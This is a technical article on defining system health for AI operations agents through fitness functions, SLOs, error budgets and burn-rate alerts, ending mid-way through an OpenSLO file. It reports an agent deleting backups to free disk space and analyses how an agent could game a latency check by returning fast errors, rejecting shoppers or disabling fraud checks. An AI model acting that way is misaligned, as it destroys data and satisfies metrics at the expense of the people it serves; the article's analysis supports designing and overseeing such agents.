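# Fitness functions and service-level objectives as definitions of system health for operations agents

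## What does an operations agent have to know about a healthy system?

An operations agent is an AI system that observes running software and can change it, with or without a person's approval. It takes over work from on-call engineers, who respond when a web service slows down or returns errors. They read the measurements, work out what went wrong, and restart a program or undo a recent release. Two of the largest cloud companies now sell such agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, put its DevOps Agent into public preview on 2 December 2025 and made it generally available on 31 March 2026. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.

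An operations agent that works alone needs a definition of "healthy" that a program can evaluate, because no engineer is there to judge from experience whether the system has recovered. Engineers have two established ways to write such a definition. A fitness function is a check or score that measures how far a system has a stated quality, such as speed or security. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for a measurement that represents users' experience, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. Either can produce a health verdict of healthy, unhealthy or unknown at any given moment.

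### What the agent sees and what it can do

An operations agent has to infer the state of a service from telemetry, the data that running software emits: metrics (numbers sampled over time, such as memory use), logs (lines of text that a program writes as it works) and traces (records of one request's path through many programs). *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), adds deployment records, configuration, source code, written procedures for known problems, and a map of which service depends on which. All of this evidence is imperfect because sampling loses some of it, clock differences and averaging distort some, and some arrives after the agent has to decide. An agent cannot recover by reasoning what nobody measured, so it must sometimes ask for another measurement or report that it cannot tell, which is why health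 has the third value "unknown".

An operations agent's usual actions are to restart a program, scale it (run more or fewer copies), roll a release back to the earlier version, change a configuration setting, or patch the code. Some agents can do far more. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Execute mitigations*, Azure SRE Agent can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool within the permissions that the customer grants, except deletions and commands that touch the store for passwords and keys. Microsoft and AWS both leave it to the customer to enable such changes. Azure SRE Agent starts with read-only access and cannot act until the customer grants it write permissions. In AWS DevOps Agent, directed actions (operations that a user explicitly asks for) that create or modify resources are off by default, according to an entry of 25 August 2026 in AWS's *What's new*.

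Permission to access a resource is separate from approval to act on it. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it, and an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, but the same page lists autonomous mode as the default for an incident response plan. A team that grants write access without checking this setting could therefore have an agent acting on its own judgment in production.

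The published research supports giving agents much less authority than that. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, classifying each by what it did in its evaluation rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen only advised a person, six investigated with read-only access, and only two could change anything. The literature they surveyed contains no controlled comparison of production outcomes for either of those two, though the vendors may have such evidence.

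### From an alert to a repair

Suppose an online shop's checkout service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, about 12 a second on average. An operations agent watches the service and may restart it, scale it, roll back its releases, limit how fast it accepts requests, and change its configuration, but the agent may not patch the code. If 1% of requests fail, there are 10,000 failures a day, some of which lose the shop an order.

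Zhao and colleagues describe an incident that could happen in such a shop. A new release of the payment service keeps objects in a cache that has no size limit. Memory fills, and the program pauses more and more often to reclaim it. Payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the retries add traffic that slows everything further until response times violate the SLO and an alert fires. The unbounded cache is the fault, the alert is a symptom, and abandoned orders are the impact. The survey defines an incident as the interval in which a service violates or credibly threatens an operational objective. This definition depends on a definition of health, because without an objective nobody can tell when an incident begins or ends.

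Restarting a copy of the payment service clears its memory and may lower response times for a while, but it doesn't fix the fault. Rolling back removes the faulty release from service, but Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the service meets its SLO again and the queues that built up downstream have returned to an acceptable level.

Mitigation stops the harm to users, and repair removes the fault that caused it. The restart is only mitigation. The rollback comes closer to repair because the running system no longer contains the fault, but the defective code is still in the repository, and somebody has to limit the cache before the next release. Microsoft demonstrated this order with a test application whose code has a switch that slows responses from about 50 to about 1,500 milliseconds. The agent rolls back the slow version, production recovers, and the agent then opens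 an issue on GitHub, where developers track work on the code.

The shop's agent would face the same choice between a restart and a rollback if the checkout service itself had a memory leak. If the agent's definition of health covers only the current response time, restarting the service every two hours will count as success indefinitely.

### Where the control loop needs a verdict

Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), set out the standard picture of software that manages software in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They called such systems "autonomic" after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. Each managed element, such as a disk, a database or a whole application service, has an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element, analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes it, using a shared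 body of knowledge throughout.

The article's worked example is an upgrade to an accounting system that installs five new modules. Within minutes, regression tests (which check whether something that used to work still does) find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component then works out which module is to blame and sends a ticket to a developer. In the article's illustration, the old version prints $1,102.98 where the new one prints $102.98, so a program can easily judge the system's health by comparing the two numbers. A slow checkout has no correct answer to compare with, so someone has to decide how slow is too slow, and for how many shoppers.

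*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024), a paper that borrows the older article's title and asks whether language models can make the vision a reality, put language-model agents in the manager's role on Sock Shop, a well-known demonstration shop made of many small services. What such agents change is the route through the loop. A fixed program follows the same path for every incident, whereas an agent picks its next step from what it has found so far. Zhao and colleagues write the agent's decision at time t as

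dₜ ∼ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P)

Here π is the agent's rule for deciding, Bₜ its current list of candidate causes, O₀:ₜ the telemetry up to now, Gₜ the map of dependencies, Kₜ its operational knowledge, T its tools and P its policies and permissions. The decision dₜ may be a query, a test, an action, a call for human help, or a decision to stop. Any action must belong to the set the agent may take without a new human decision. Health is part of the agent's goal and has no symbol in the formula. The survey gives that goal as restoring the operational target while limiting investigation time, tool cost and the risk of the action.

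In practice the agent needs a health verdict at four points in the loop. The first is when it has to notice a problem, which is difficult when traffic is thin. At four in the morning the checkout may receive so few requests that two failures in a minute look like a collapse. The second is when it chooses an action. Here the verdict has to be a forecast that covers everything the action might affect as well as the measure that went wrong. For example, limiting the request rate will shorten the checkout's response times by turning shoppers away, but the change will look like a pure gain if the definition of health counts only accepted requests.

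After acting, the agent has to check the effect. In Microsoft's example, an alert reports high memory on a production service. The agent finds memory at 94% after two hours of growth, sees no recent release, and retrieves a record that a restart resolved a similar issue earlier. It restarts the service, reads memory at 42% and declares the incident resolved. A product illustration need not include a full post-mortem, but this check only repeats the measurement that triggered the alert. A restart frees memory whatever the fault is, so the reading would look just as good if a leak remained, and the earlier issue is some reason to suspect one. The example also includes no measurement of whether users' requests succeed.

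Finally, an agent has to know when to stop. Without a criterion for "well enough", it may keep adjusting a service that has recovered, and each adjustment could break it again. In the payment incident, an agent that stops as soon as response times look normal stops too early, because the queues are still full. The agent also needs a criterion for giving up and calling a person.

Kephart and Chess recognized how important these definitions would be. They wrote that autonomic systems would reduce human error overall but "greatly magnify the consequences" of any error people make in specifying goals. Such errors would be hard to trace because a goal acts on the system only indirectly. They concluded that engineers would need to get the goals right in the first place and also make systems behave reasonably when the goals are wrong.

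### Testing the system and testing the agent

A check on the service is different from a check on the agent, though people often use the same terms for both. Since 9 October 2026, AWS customers have been able to request a review of an agent's completed investigation, and the review gives an overall verdict of helpful or not helpful. The verdict grades the agent's answer, so it could be "helpful" while the checkout is failing every request, because a correct diagnosis doesn't fix the fault by itself. The term "fitness function" is also used for both kinds of check. A podcast from Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends that teams use fitness functions to make sure an AI system serves its intended purpose, in which case they test the AI system itself.

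Some benchmarks score diagnosis and mitigation separately. SREGym injects a fault into a clean test environment and asks an agent to resolve it. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a later benchmark, cites frontier agents' best results on SREGym as 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for mitigation. The two scores may come from different agents, so the gap between them does not show how often an agent restored a system it had misunderstood. This can happen, since a restart will clear some faults that nobody has identified. It is more dangerous for a shop when an agent understands the fault but fails to restore the system. Zhao and colleagues warn that a coherent explanation does not establish a correct diagnosis or a safe mitigation, and they want validation against the state of the service itself.

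### What practitioners found missing in 2026

From 1 to 3 February 2026, Thoughtworks and the software author Martin Fowler hosted *The future of software development retreat*, an invitation-only event in Deer Valley, Utah, about what AI is doing to their profession. Fowler's colleagues wrote a 17-page summary of the discussions, *The future of software engineering* (2026), which Fowler mentions in *Fragments* (2026). The summary follows the Chatham House Rule and names no participant or employer. Its section on operations contains no measurements, so it is the considered opinion of experienced people rather than a finding.

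The participants distinguished self-healing systems, which return to a known good state, from self-improving systems, which actively raise their own non-functional qualities, meaning how well they do their work (speed, reliability, security) rather than what they do. Kephart and Chess made nearly the same distinction in 2003 between self-healing and self-optimisation. It matters for defining health because self-healing needs only a gate, a check that must pass. Once the checkout meets its target, the agent can stop. Self-improvement needs an objective, a quantity that the agent tries to raise, with no natural stopping point. The checkout agent could always add more copies of the service to save a few milliseconds, and the shop would pay for every copy.

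Even self-healing, the participants thought, requires four things that most organisations lack:

- a clear ledger of every change, so that an agent can find out what happened;
- an operating system for agents, with identity controls and limits on permissions;
- strong general-purpose mitigations that need no change to the code, such as rollback and feature flags (switches that turn a feature off without a new release);
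- fitness functions that define "healthy" in terms an agent can evaluate.

Participants at the retreat regarded code changes as the last resort in an incident, though Rachel Laycock of Thoughtworks, who was there, writes in the company's *Reflections on the Future of Software Engineering Retreat* that "most agreed" on that point. The summary estimates that self-healing is two to five years away and identifies the main obstacle as knowledge that senior engineers almost never write down.

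Commercial products have since supplied parts of this list. Azure SRE Agent acts under its own managed identity, respects locks on resources and logs every action it takes, though this log covers much less than a ledger of everyone's changes would. Vendors can help least with the health definition. A checkout that takes five seconds is too slow, while a nightly sales report that takes five minutes may be fine, and only the shop can make that judgment. The summary gives this fourth prerequisite one line and no example of a fitness function.

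An incident described by participants at the follow-up retreat in Engelberg, Switzerland, in June 2026 suggests what a definition of system health would have to contain. According to Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), the report on the retreat, an agent ran low on disk space and deleted backups to free some room. Measured by free disk space, the machine was healthier afterwards. A check that the latest backup still existed would have failed, if somebody had written one.

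## What is a fitness function, and what changes when an agent acts on it?

The Deer Valley participants asked for fitness functions but gave no example of one. The term comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program searches for a good design by generating candidates, scoring them, and building new candidates from those that score well. The fitness function produces the score. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) defines it as a function f: X → ℝ that maps every candidate in a set X to a real number. Software architects later borrowed the term for checks on a system's qualities, which they mostly use to stop bad changes rather than to search for good ones. An operations agent that tries to make a check pass is using it to search, as in evolutionary computation.

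### Scores that guide a search

O'Reilly's *Fitness Functions*, a chapter of the book that brought the term to software architects, gives the example of designing a wing with a genetic algorithm. The program starts with random designs and scores each one for wind resistance, weight, air flow and so on. It then picks parents, favoring those with high scores, combines pairs of them into offspring, makes small random changes, and repeats the cycle until time runs out.

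Hill climbing is simpler. As Harman, McMinn and colleagues describe it in *Search Based Software Engineering*, the search starts from a candidate s, looks at similar candidates (its neighbours), moves to a neighbour s′ if fit(s′) > fit(s), and stops when no neighbour scores higher. For the shop's checkout service, it might start with six copies, try five and seven, and keep whichever number scores best. It can get stuck on a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours but lower than a very different candidate, such as rolling back the release.

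Neither method refers to wings or checkouts, so the score has to include everything the engineers want. Wilkerson and Tauritz (2010), in *Outlining A Practitioners Guide to Fitness Function Design*, therefore have designers begin by extracting each requirement of a valid solution from the problem's specification. Their running example is the travelling salesperson problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If the function measured only length, the best trip would be one that visited no cities.

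In *Search-based software engineering*, Harman and Jones (2001) proposed treating software problems the same way. They argued that search could balance competing constraints and find acceptable solutions where perfect ones are impossible or impractical. Many software engineering problems already have this form, such as finding the smallest set of tests that exercises every branch of a program. To start, an engineer needs only a fitness function and a way to represent candidate solutions. Harman and colleagues point out that existing software metrics are often good first choices for the fitness function.

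Harman and Clark had made that point in the title of a 2004 paper, *Metrics Are Fitness Functions Too*. Engineers had used metrics to assess software, and they argued that a program could use the same metrics to improve it. A good metric for this purpose is quick to compute, because a search evaluates many candidates, and approximately continuous, so that a small change to a candidate makes a small change to the score. Harman and Clark also wanted a large space of candidates and no known best solution, since otherwise there would be little reason to search.

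Health checks on a running service often lack the first two properties. A pass/fail check isn't continuous. If 5% of checkout requests are slow and the limit is 1%, the check fails whether an action brings the share down to 2% or does nothing. Researchers call a region where the score stays flat a plateau, and *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* describes how the score can stay constant for long stretches of a search while the candidates keep changing. An agent built on a language model can work around this by reading logs and reasoning about causes instead of relying on the score alone.

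Evaluating each candidate also takes time. Harman and colleagues count it as an advantage of software that a search can score the actual product, while other engineers often have to score a simulation. For a live checkout, though, that means trying each candidate on shoppers and waiting minutes for the result. Harman, Clark and Ó Cinnéide (2013) write that search requires surrogate metrics, which stand in for the measure of real interest, and that researchers have studied them less. Memory use is one such surrogate in operations. An agent can read it seconds after a restart, long before enough requests have arrived to judge response times.

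Harman and Clark also suggested using search to test the metrics themselves, and Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues did so in *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (2012). They chose five metrics of cohesion, which is how closely the parts of a class (a unit of code) belong together. A program then applied refactorings, which are small changes that preserve the code's behaviour, to eight Java systems totalling about 300,000 lines. It kept a refactoring only if at least one of the five metrics improved, and it kept 3,453. The metrics disagreed with each other in 55% of cases, and one of them, LCOM5, got worse about as often as it got better.

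That acceptance rule allows steps that help one metric and hurt the other four, so the 55% figure applies to this kind of search and may not hold for ordinary programming. But an agent that pursues a single number is doing this same kind of search. If five measures of one fairly narrow quality of code diverge so much, a team should be cautious about letting one number represent the health of a whole service.

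### From a score to an architectural check

Ford, Parsons and Kua (2017), in *Building Evolutionary Architectures*, wanted software to change in small steps without losing the qualities its architects cared about. In O'Reilly's chapter, they define an architectural fitness function as something that "provides an objective integrity assessment of some architectural characteristic(s)". *The Fitness Function Testing Pyramid*, an O'Reilly chapter from a different book, quotes them as also calling it "an objective function" that summarises how close a design comes to its aims. In the first phrase "objective" means impartial, but an objective function is a quantity to maximise, as in the wing example.

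Inspection became the more prominent use. Ford, Parsons and colleagues (2022), in *Building Evolutionary Architectures, 2nd Edition*, have a chapter on fitness functions as automated governance, which enforces design rules without review boards. They write that governance wasn't part of their original conception. In the first edition, the fictional company PenultimateWidgets puts changes to its invoicing service through a deployment pipeline, a series of automated stages between a change and the live system. The stages test the code, its scalability, its security and its connections to other services. Security specialists and auditors then review the change by hand, and the pipeline deploys it only if both report success.

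Ford and colleagues count any tool that helps assess an architectural characteristic as a fitness function, including monitoring. *The Up-and-Running Guide to Architectural Fitness Functions* (2023) is stricter. It requires a failure to have a concrete effect, such as a blocked deployment or an alert, and this separates a fitness function from traditional monitoring. An operations agent can supply the effect itself, so it needs the function to provide a verdict. Chaos Monkey, one of the best-known examples in Ford and colleagues' book, is incomplete by that standard. Netflix uses it to cause failures in its own running systems so that its teams have to build services that withstand them. As the book describes it, Chaos Monkey creates the test conditions, and another check has to establish whether the service coped.

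The book classifies fitness functions in several ways. Here are five of them, with examples from the shop:

| Distinction | Example of one kind | Example of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic (one aspect) or holistic (several in combination) | Response time of the checkout | Response time of the checkout at peak traffic with stricter security settings |
| Triggered (by an event) or continual | A load test before every release | A monitor that times shoppers' requests all day |
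| Static (fixed threshold) or dynamic (threshold depends on context) | 300 ms at all hours | 300 ms normally, 500 ms when traffic is more than double the average |
| Automated or manual | A program that counts critical security findings | A specialist who reviews the payment code |
| Intentional (planned from the start) or emergent (added as the need appears) | The response-time limit that the shop set before launch | A check that the latest backup exists, added after an agent deleted one |

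The categories combine freely. Many of a team's existing fitness functions will be triggered tests of code, which produce no new results for a service whose code hasn't changed. An operations agent mostly needs automated, continual functions. It can comply with a manual one by waiting for the reviewer, but it can't evaluate the function itself.

### Writing a definition out in full

A dependency rule is the easiest kind of fitness function to write. Developers divide a program into modules, and a rule about which module may use which keeps a change in one from spreading to the others. In the example from Ford and colleagues, the three modules handle web pages, stored data (persistence), and shared utilities. The web and persistence modules may use the utilities, and no other dependency is allowed.

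```
function dependencies_ok(code):
    allowed = { web → util, persistence → util }
    for each place where module A uses a different module B:
        if (A → B) is not in allowed:
            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

The verdict depends only on the source code, so the same code always gets the same verdict, and a developer can run the check before submitting a change.

A latency check is harder because it depends on measurements of a running system. Thoughtworks' *Fitness function-driven development* has a one-line version, which passes if a transaction's round-trip time is under 10 seconds. A developer reading it can guess the intention. For a program that has to act on the result, the line leaves open which transactions count, where the clock starts, how many to measure, and what to conclude if no reading arrives. Here is a version for the checkout that settles those questions:

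```
function checkout_latency(now):
    requests = all shoppers' requests to the checkout,
               timed at the load balancer,
               in the 5 minutes before now
    if the newest data are over 1 minute old
       or there are fewer than 100 requests:
        return UNKNOWN
    fast = number of requests answered within 300 ms
    if fast / number of requests ≥ 99%:
        return HEALTHY
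    return UNHEALTHY
```

A complete definition of this kind has six parts, and an engineer could reasonably choose differently on each.

- The signal is the share of requests answered within 300 ms. An average would be simpler, but a few very slow requests can disappear in it.
- The place of measurement is the load balancer, the machine that distributes incoming requests among the copies of the checkout. A timer inside the checkout program would miss the time that requests spend waiting to reach it, and a timer in the shopper's browser would include the shopper's own connection.
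- The scope is every shopper's request to the checkout. It excludes automated test traffic, which is often faster than real traffic and would flatter the result.
- The time window is five minutes. At the shop's average rate that is about 3,500 requests. A shorter window reacts sooner but gives more false alarms.
- The threshold is 99%, which allows about 35 slow requests in an average window.
- The verdict when data are missing is "unknown". Without that rule, a failure in the monitoring system could look like a perfectly quiet service, or like a total outage.

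GitHub had a definition with most of these parts when it replaced the program that merges two versions of a file. Ford and colleagues describe how its engineers used their own tool, Scientist, to run the new code alongside the old in 1% of merges. Users always received the old code's result. Scientist compared the two results, timed both programs, and logged every error in the new one. After four days, with no mismatches or slow cases in the last 24 hours, the engineers removed the old code. Unlike the shop's agent, they had a correct answer for every merge, because the old program gave them one.

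### A gate and an objective

The same function can serve as a gate that a change must pass or as an objective whose score somebody tries to raise. In a deployment pipeline, it is a gate. Suppose a developer adds gift cards to the checkout, and the pipeline runs `checkout_latency` on a small share of traffic before releasing the change to everyone. Any effect on latency is a side effect of the developer's work on gift cards, so a change that passes is probably fast. The check only has to catch developers' accidental mistakes.

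People don't always use fitness functions this way. Thoughtworks describes them as automated gatekeepers but also suggests giving them to product teams, who then write code to make them pass, as they would with a test. AWS's *Using Cloud Fitness Functions to Drive Evolutionary Architecture* advises following the trend of a measure rather than its absolute value, which makes the measure an objective. In its example, a company has suffered outages because engineers change servers by hand, so it counts the sessions in which they log in to a server and type commands, and tries to reduce that number. AWS remarks that the measure also rewards teams for moving to serverless computing, where the cloud provider runs the servers and the customer's engineers don't log in to them. That may be a good move, but nobody had planned it. A team could also lower the count by leaving a faulty server alone.

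An operations agent told to make `checkout_latency` return HEALTHY has the function as its objective from the start. Suppose a new release makes 5% of checkout requests wait a second or more for the payment service, though they do eventually succeed. The agent may roll back releases, limit traffic and change configuration. This is what some of its options would do, with invented but plausible numbers:

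| Action | Answered within 300 ms | Verdict | Extra requests that fail per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 95% | Unhealthy | 0 |
| Roll back the release | 99.6% | Healthy | 0 |
| Stop waiting for the payment service after 250 ms and return an error | 100% | Healthy | 50,000 |
| Reject four out of five requests immediately | 99% | Healthy | 800,000 |

The function doesn't measure whether the answer was correct, so a quick error counts as a fast response. If the agent only has to pass, the last three actions are equally good, and it has to choose between them on some other basis. It might choose the action it thinks the shop wants, or the one that is quickest to carry out, and changing a timeout may well be quicker than a rollback. If the agent has to raise the percentage, changing the timeout scores higher than the rollback.

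The function had the same flaw when it was a gate. A developer could have shipped a 250 ms timeout, and the pipeline would have approved it. But developers would do this only occasionally, by accident, and a person looking at the error rate would probably notice. An agent that compares actions by the function's verdicts searches a set of actions that includes those the function wrongly approves, and it may do so every time the checkout slows down. To serve as an objective rather than a gate, the function therefore has to be right about every action the agent can take, not just the changes people typically make.

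Unlike a hill-climbing program, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about running services, so it would probably recognise that a shop doesn't want its checkout to reject 80% of shoppers. Experiments would have to show how far this holds in general. But if the shop is safe only because the agent understands what the function was for, it is relying on the agent's judgment to protect shoppers rather than on the definition, which it wrote because it needed something it could inspect in advance.

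The obvious correction is to count a request as fast only if it also succeeds. Assuming the remaining requests succeed as before, the timeout then scores 95% and the rejections 19%, so both fail, and the rollback passes. Wilkerson and Tauritz start by writing each requirement into the function, whereas here the missing requirement was found by going through the agent's possible actions. Going through them again for a milder slowdown reveals another missing requirement. Suppose the slow requests take about 400 ms rather than a second or more, and the shop's configuration includes a switch for the fraud check, which takes 200 ms of that time. Turning the fraud check off would bring those requests down to about 200 ms with every order still succeeding, and the corrected function would return HEALTHY.

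## How does a service-level objective become a verdict a program can compute?

The shop's `checkout_latency` function evaluates five minutes at a time and sets no limit on how many bad periods a month may contain. Some failure is normal in any large system, so the shop also has to decide how much to accept. An SLO expresses that decision as a number, which a program can use to calculate how serious a given failure rate is. The method comes from two books by Google's site reliability engineers, and several monitoring vendors have adopted it along with many of its thresholds.

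### Counting good requests

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the earlier book, defines a service-level indicator (SLI), the measurement behind an SLO, as a "carefully defined quantitative measure" of some aspect of a service. According to O'Reilly's *Choosing Good Service Level Objectives*, the SLI helps a team judge whether a service is performing as it should, and the SLO helps them judge whether it does so often enough.

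Almost any measurement qualifies as an SLI under that definition, and one of the chapter's own examples of an SLO is an average response time under 100 ms. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, from the later book, is more particular and recommends a ratio of two counts. Chronosphere's *SRE Fundamentals* gives the ratio as

SLI = good events / valid events

An event is valid if it should be counted, which includes shoppers' requests but not automated test traffic. In Google's worked example, a mobile game, a request is bad if the server reports its own error (a status code from 500 to 599) and good otherwise. The shop can use this rule for an availability SLI and keep its 300 ms limit as a separate latency SLI. A checkout that quickly charges the wrong price would score well on both, so correctness needs its own SLI.

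This kind of ratio always lies between 0% and 100%, and every tool can take the same three inputs: a numerator, a denominator and a threshold. It also shows slow requests that an average would hide.

Many teams track percentiles for that reason. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish. But percentiles from several servers cannot be averaged to get the percentile for all their requests. Suppose two copies of the checkout each handle 1,000 requests. On copy A, 15 requests take 1,000 ms and the rest take 100 ms, so its 99th percentile is 1,000 ms. On copy B, every request takes 100 ms. The average of the two percentiles is 550 ms, but only 15 of the 2,000 requests were slow, so the combined 99th percentile is 100 ms. If copy A instead has 25 slow requests, neither copy's percentile changes and the average is still 550 ms, but the combined 99th percentile rises to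 1,000 ms.

A program can add request counts from every copy of a service and compare the resulting ratio with a threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the service passes if 1,985 of 2,000 requests finish within 300 ms (99.25%) and fails if only 1,975 do (98.75%). Counts can also be added over time, so twelve five-minute counts give the count for an hour. The program must add the counts before dividing, because averaging the ratios would give a copy with ten requests as much weight as one with ten thousand.

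### The error budget and the burn rate

The error budget is the amount of failure that an SLO allows in its period. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* gives the formula, in which an eligible event is the same thing as a valid one:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × valid events in the period

For the checkout, a target of 99.9% over 30 days allows 0.1% of 30,000,000 requests to fail, which is 30,000.

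Google gives several reasons for not aiming at 100%. Each additional nine costs more and benefits users less, because their own connections fail too. Change is also the most common cause of outages, so a team held to 100% could never update its service. The same applies to an operations agent, since restarts, rollbacks and configuration edits are all changes. With a target of 100%, any failure would call for the agent to act, and that action might cause another failure.

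The burn rate measures how fast a service is spending its budget:

burn rate = error rate / (1 − SLO)

At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 2 it lasts 15 days. In a total outage of a service with a 99.9% target, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes. If traffic is steady, the share of the budget that a problem uses is

share spent = burn rate × duration / period

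If 1.44% of checkout requests start to fail, the burn rate is 1.44% / 0.1% = 14.4. The checkout receives about 41,667 requests in an hour, and 600 of them fail, which uses 2% of the budget of 30,000 failures. The formula gives the same answer, since 14.4 × 1 hour / 720 hours = 2%. At that rate, the budget will run out after 50 hours.

### Alerting on two windows

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* first shows why a program should not raise an alert whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%. This rule detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but ten minutes at a 0.1% error rate use only 0.02% of the monthly error budget. A team could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all, and still meet its SLO. An agent with permission to restart things could respond to each alert by disrupting a service that is meeting its target.

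Measuring over 36 hours removes most of these false alarms, but after a short total outage the alert stays on for another day and a half. Requiring the error rate to stay high for some time before the alert fires can miss repeated short outages. In an example from Google, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten and never triggers the alert, because the timer resets after each outage. Each outage uses almost 12% of the error budget.

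Google recommends choosing what share of the budget is worth an alert and deriving a burn-rate threshold from it. If losing 2% of the budget in one hour is worth an alert, the threshold is 2% × 720 hours / 1 hour = 14.4. The burn rate must exceed this threshold over both the last hour and the last five minutes. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* uses the same windows and threshold. These are the suggested starting values, with the checkout's failures added. A page interrupts the on-call engineer at once, while a ticket can wait for the next working day.

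| Long window | Short window | Burn-rate threshold | Budget spent | Checkout failures | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | 600 | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | 1,500 | Page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | 3,000 | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | 3,000 | Ticket |

As a function for the shop's agent, the two paging rules look like this:

```
function burn_rate(window):
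    return (failed requests in window
            / valid requests in window) / 0.001

function urgent_problem():
    fast = burn_rate(1 hour)  > 14.4
           and burn_rate(5 minutes)  > 14.4
    slow = burn_rate(6 hours) > 6
           and burn_rate(30 minutes) > 6
    return fast or slow
```

The long window shows whether the problem is large enough to matter, and the short window shows whether it is still happening. Suppose the checkout fails completely and the agent fixes it after ten minutes by rolling back the release. The error rate over the last hour is then 16.7%, and it stays above 1.44% for another 59 minutes. An agent that looked only at the long window would conclude that its rollback had failed, and might try another fix on a service that already works. The five-minute window drops below the threshold about five minutes after the errors stop.

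The rule fires about 52 seconds into a total checkout outage, but smaller problems take much longer to detect. If 1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 10, which is below the rule's threshold of 14.4, so only the six-hour rule fires, after 3.6 hours and 1,500 failures. Google advises teams to set these numbers partly by how many pages their engineers already receive. Frequent alerts don't tire an agent, so a team could let it investigate at a lower burn rate with read-only access and require the higher thresholds before it makes changes.

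The thresholds also depend on the target and the period. The burn rate cannot exceed 1 / (1 − SLO), which is 10 for a 90% target, so the 14.4 rule would not fire for such a service even in a total outage. With a 99.999% target, a total outage uses up the monthly budget in 26 seconds. Google notes that many monitoring systems collect data less often than that, so even an automated response may come too late. OpenObserve's *SLO alerts* suggests one-hour window thresholds of 16.8 for a 7-day SLO, 14.4 for 30 days and 21.6 for 90 days.

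Thin traffic causes trouble for any of these rules. In another example from Google, a service with a 99.9% target receives ten requests an hour. A single failure is an hourly error rate of 10% and uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget. The workbook puts the burn rate at 1,000, though by its own definition it is 10% / 0.1% = 100. Either figure would page an engineer over one request. The suggested remedies all have costs:

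- Artificial requests provide more data, but their successes can hide a fault that affects only real users.
- Pooling several small services can hide the complete failure of one.
- A lower target reduces the noise, but it is a business decision that affects more than the alerts.

For an agent, the minimum of 100 requests in `checkout_latency` is a cheap safeguard.

### "Within its SLO" and "healthy now"

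A service can violate its SLO while working perfectly, and meet it during an outage. Here are both situations for the checkout, with steady traffic and no other failures:

| Situation | Last 5 minutes | Last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A total outage of 44 minutes ten days ago | 100% good, so healthy | 30,556 failures, so the target is missed |
| A total outage that began two minutes ago | 60% good, so unhealthy | 1,389 failures, so the target is met |

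The failures of ten days ago can't be undone, and they count against the target until they drop out of the 30-day window. An agent told to bring the checkout back within its SLO would therefore keep working on a healthy service for another 20 days. Zhao and colleagues consider recovery complete only when the service meets its SLO again. That rule makes sense only if the agent applies the target to recent requests.

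The agent should therefore use "healthy now", measured by burn rates over two windows, to detect problems. Chronosphere's *Service Level Objectives* explains that burn-rate alerts behave the same way regardless of previous outages.

The agent also needs recent data to choose an action. If it splits the last few minutes of requests by release and by copy, it may find that all the failures come from the newest release. The 30-day figure mixes several releases, so it can't show this.

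The agent needs a stricter threshold for "healthy now" than the alert's to decide when to stop. The one-hour alert clears once the burn rate falls below 14.4, when as many as 1.4% of requests may still be failing, or about 14,000 a day. A better stopping point is a burn rate of 1 or less, or the level before the incident if that was lower. Five minutes of data is too little to establish this. The SLO allows three or four failures in the roughly 3,500 requests received in that time, and a service running exactly at its target would have four or more nearly half the time by chance.

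The remaining error budget is the right basis for deciding how much risk to take. Google recommends agreeing in advance on a written policy for what happens when the budget runs out. Typically the team stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service is back within its SLO. A team could apply the same idea to its agent, letting it try an unproven configuration change by itself while most of the budget remains but requiring approval once the budget is nearly gone. Any such freeze has to exempt mitigation. Otherwise, once a long outage had used up the budget, the freeze would block the agent from making the rollback that would end the outage.

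A budget also lets a team compare different risks in one unit. In the mobile game example, a bad release uses 13% of a four-week budget and a failed database server uses 65%. Bad releases happen two or three times a year and the server fails once in five years, so Google estimates that releases use about twice as much budget on average, and the team should fix them first. An agent could compare a restart with a rollback in the same way. It would still need the burn rate, because the remaining budget doesn't show how quickly the rest was used. OpenObserve notes that one bad hour or a gradual loss over two weeks could use 75% of a budget, and only the bad hour would justify looking for a single large fault.

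The budget can also reveal a fault that the agent's repairs keep hiding. In the checkout with a memory leak, the agent restarts one of six copies every two hours. If the copy is down for a minute and the load balancer keeps sending it requests, each restart causes about 116 failures. The burn rate is only 2.8 in an hour with a restart, so neither paging rule fires, and the checkout looks healthy between restarts. Over 30 days the restarts cause about 41,700 failures, well over the budget of 30,000. The three-day rule in the table would open a ticket after a little more than two days.

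### Writing the SLO as a file

OpenSLO is an open, vendor-neutral format for writing SLOs as text files that a program can read. The availability target for the checkout could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: openslo/v1
kind: SLO
metadata:
  name: checkout-availability
spec:
  service: checkout
  indicator:
    metadata:
      name: checkout-good-requests
    spec:
      ratioMetric:
        counter: true
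        good:
          metricSource:
            type: Prometheus
            spec:
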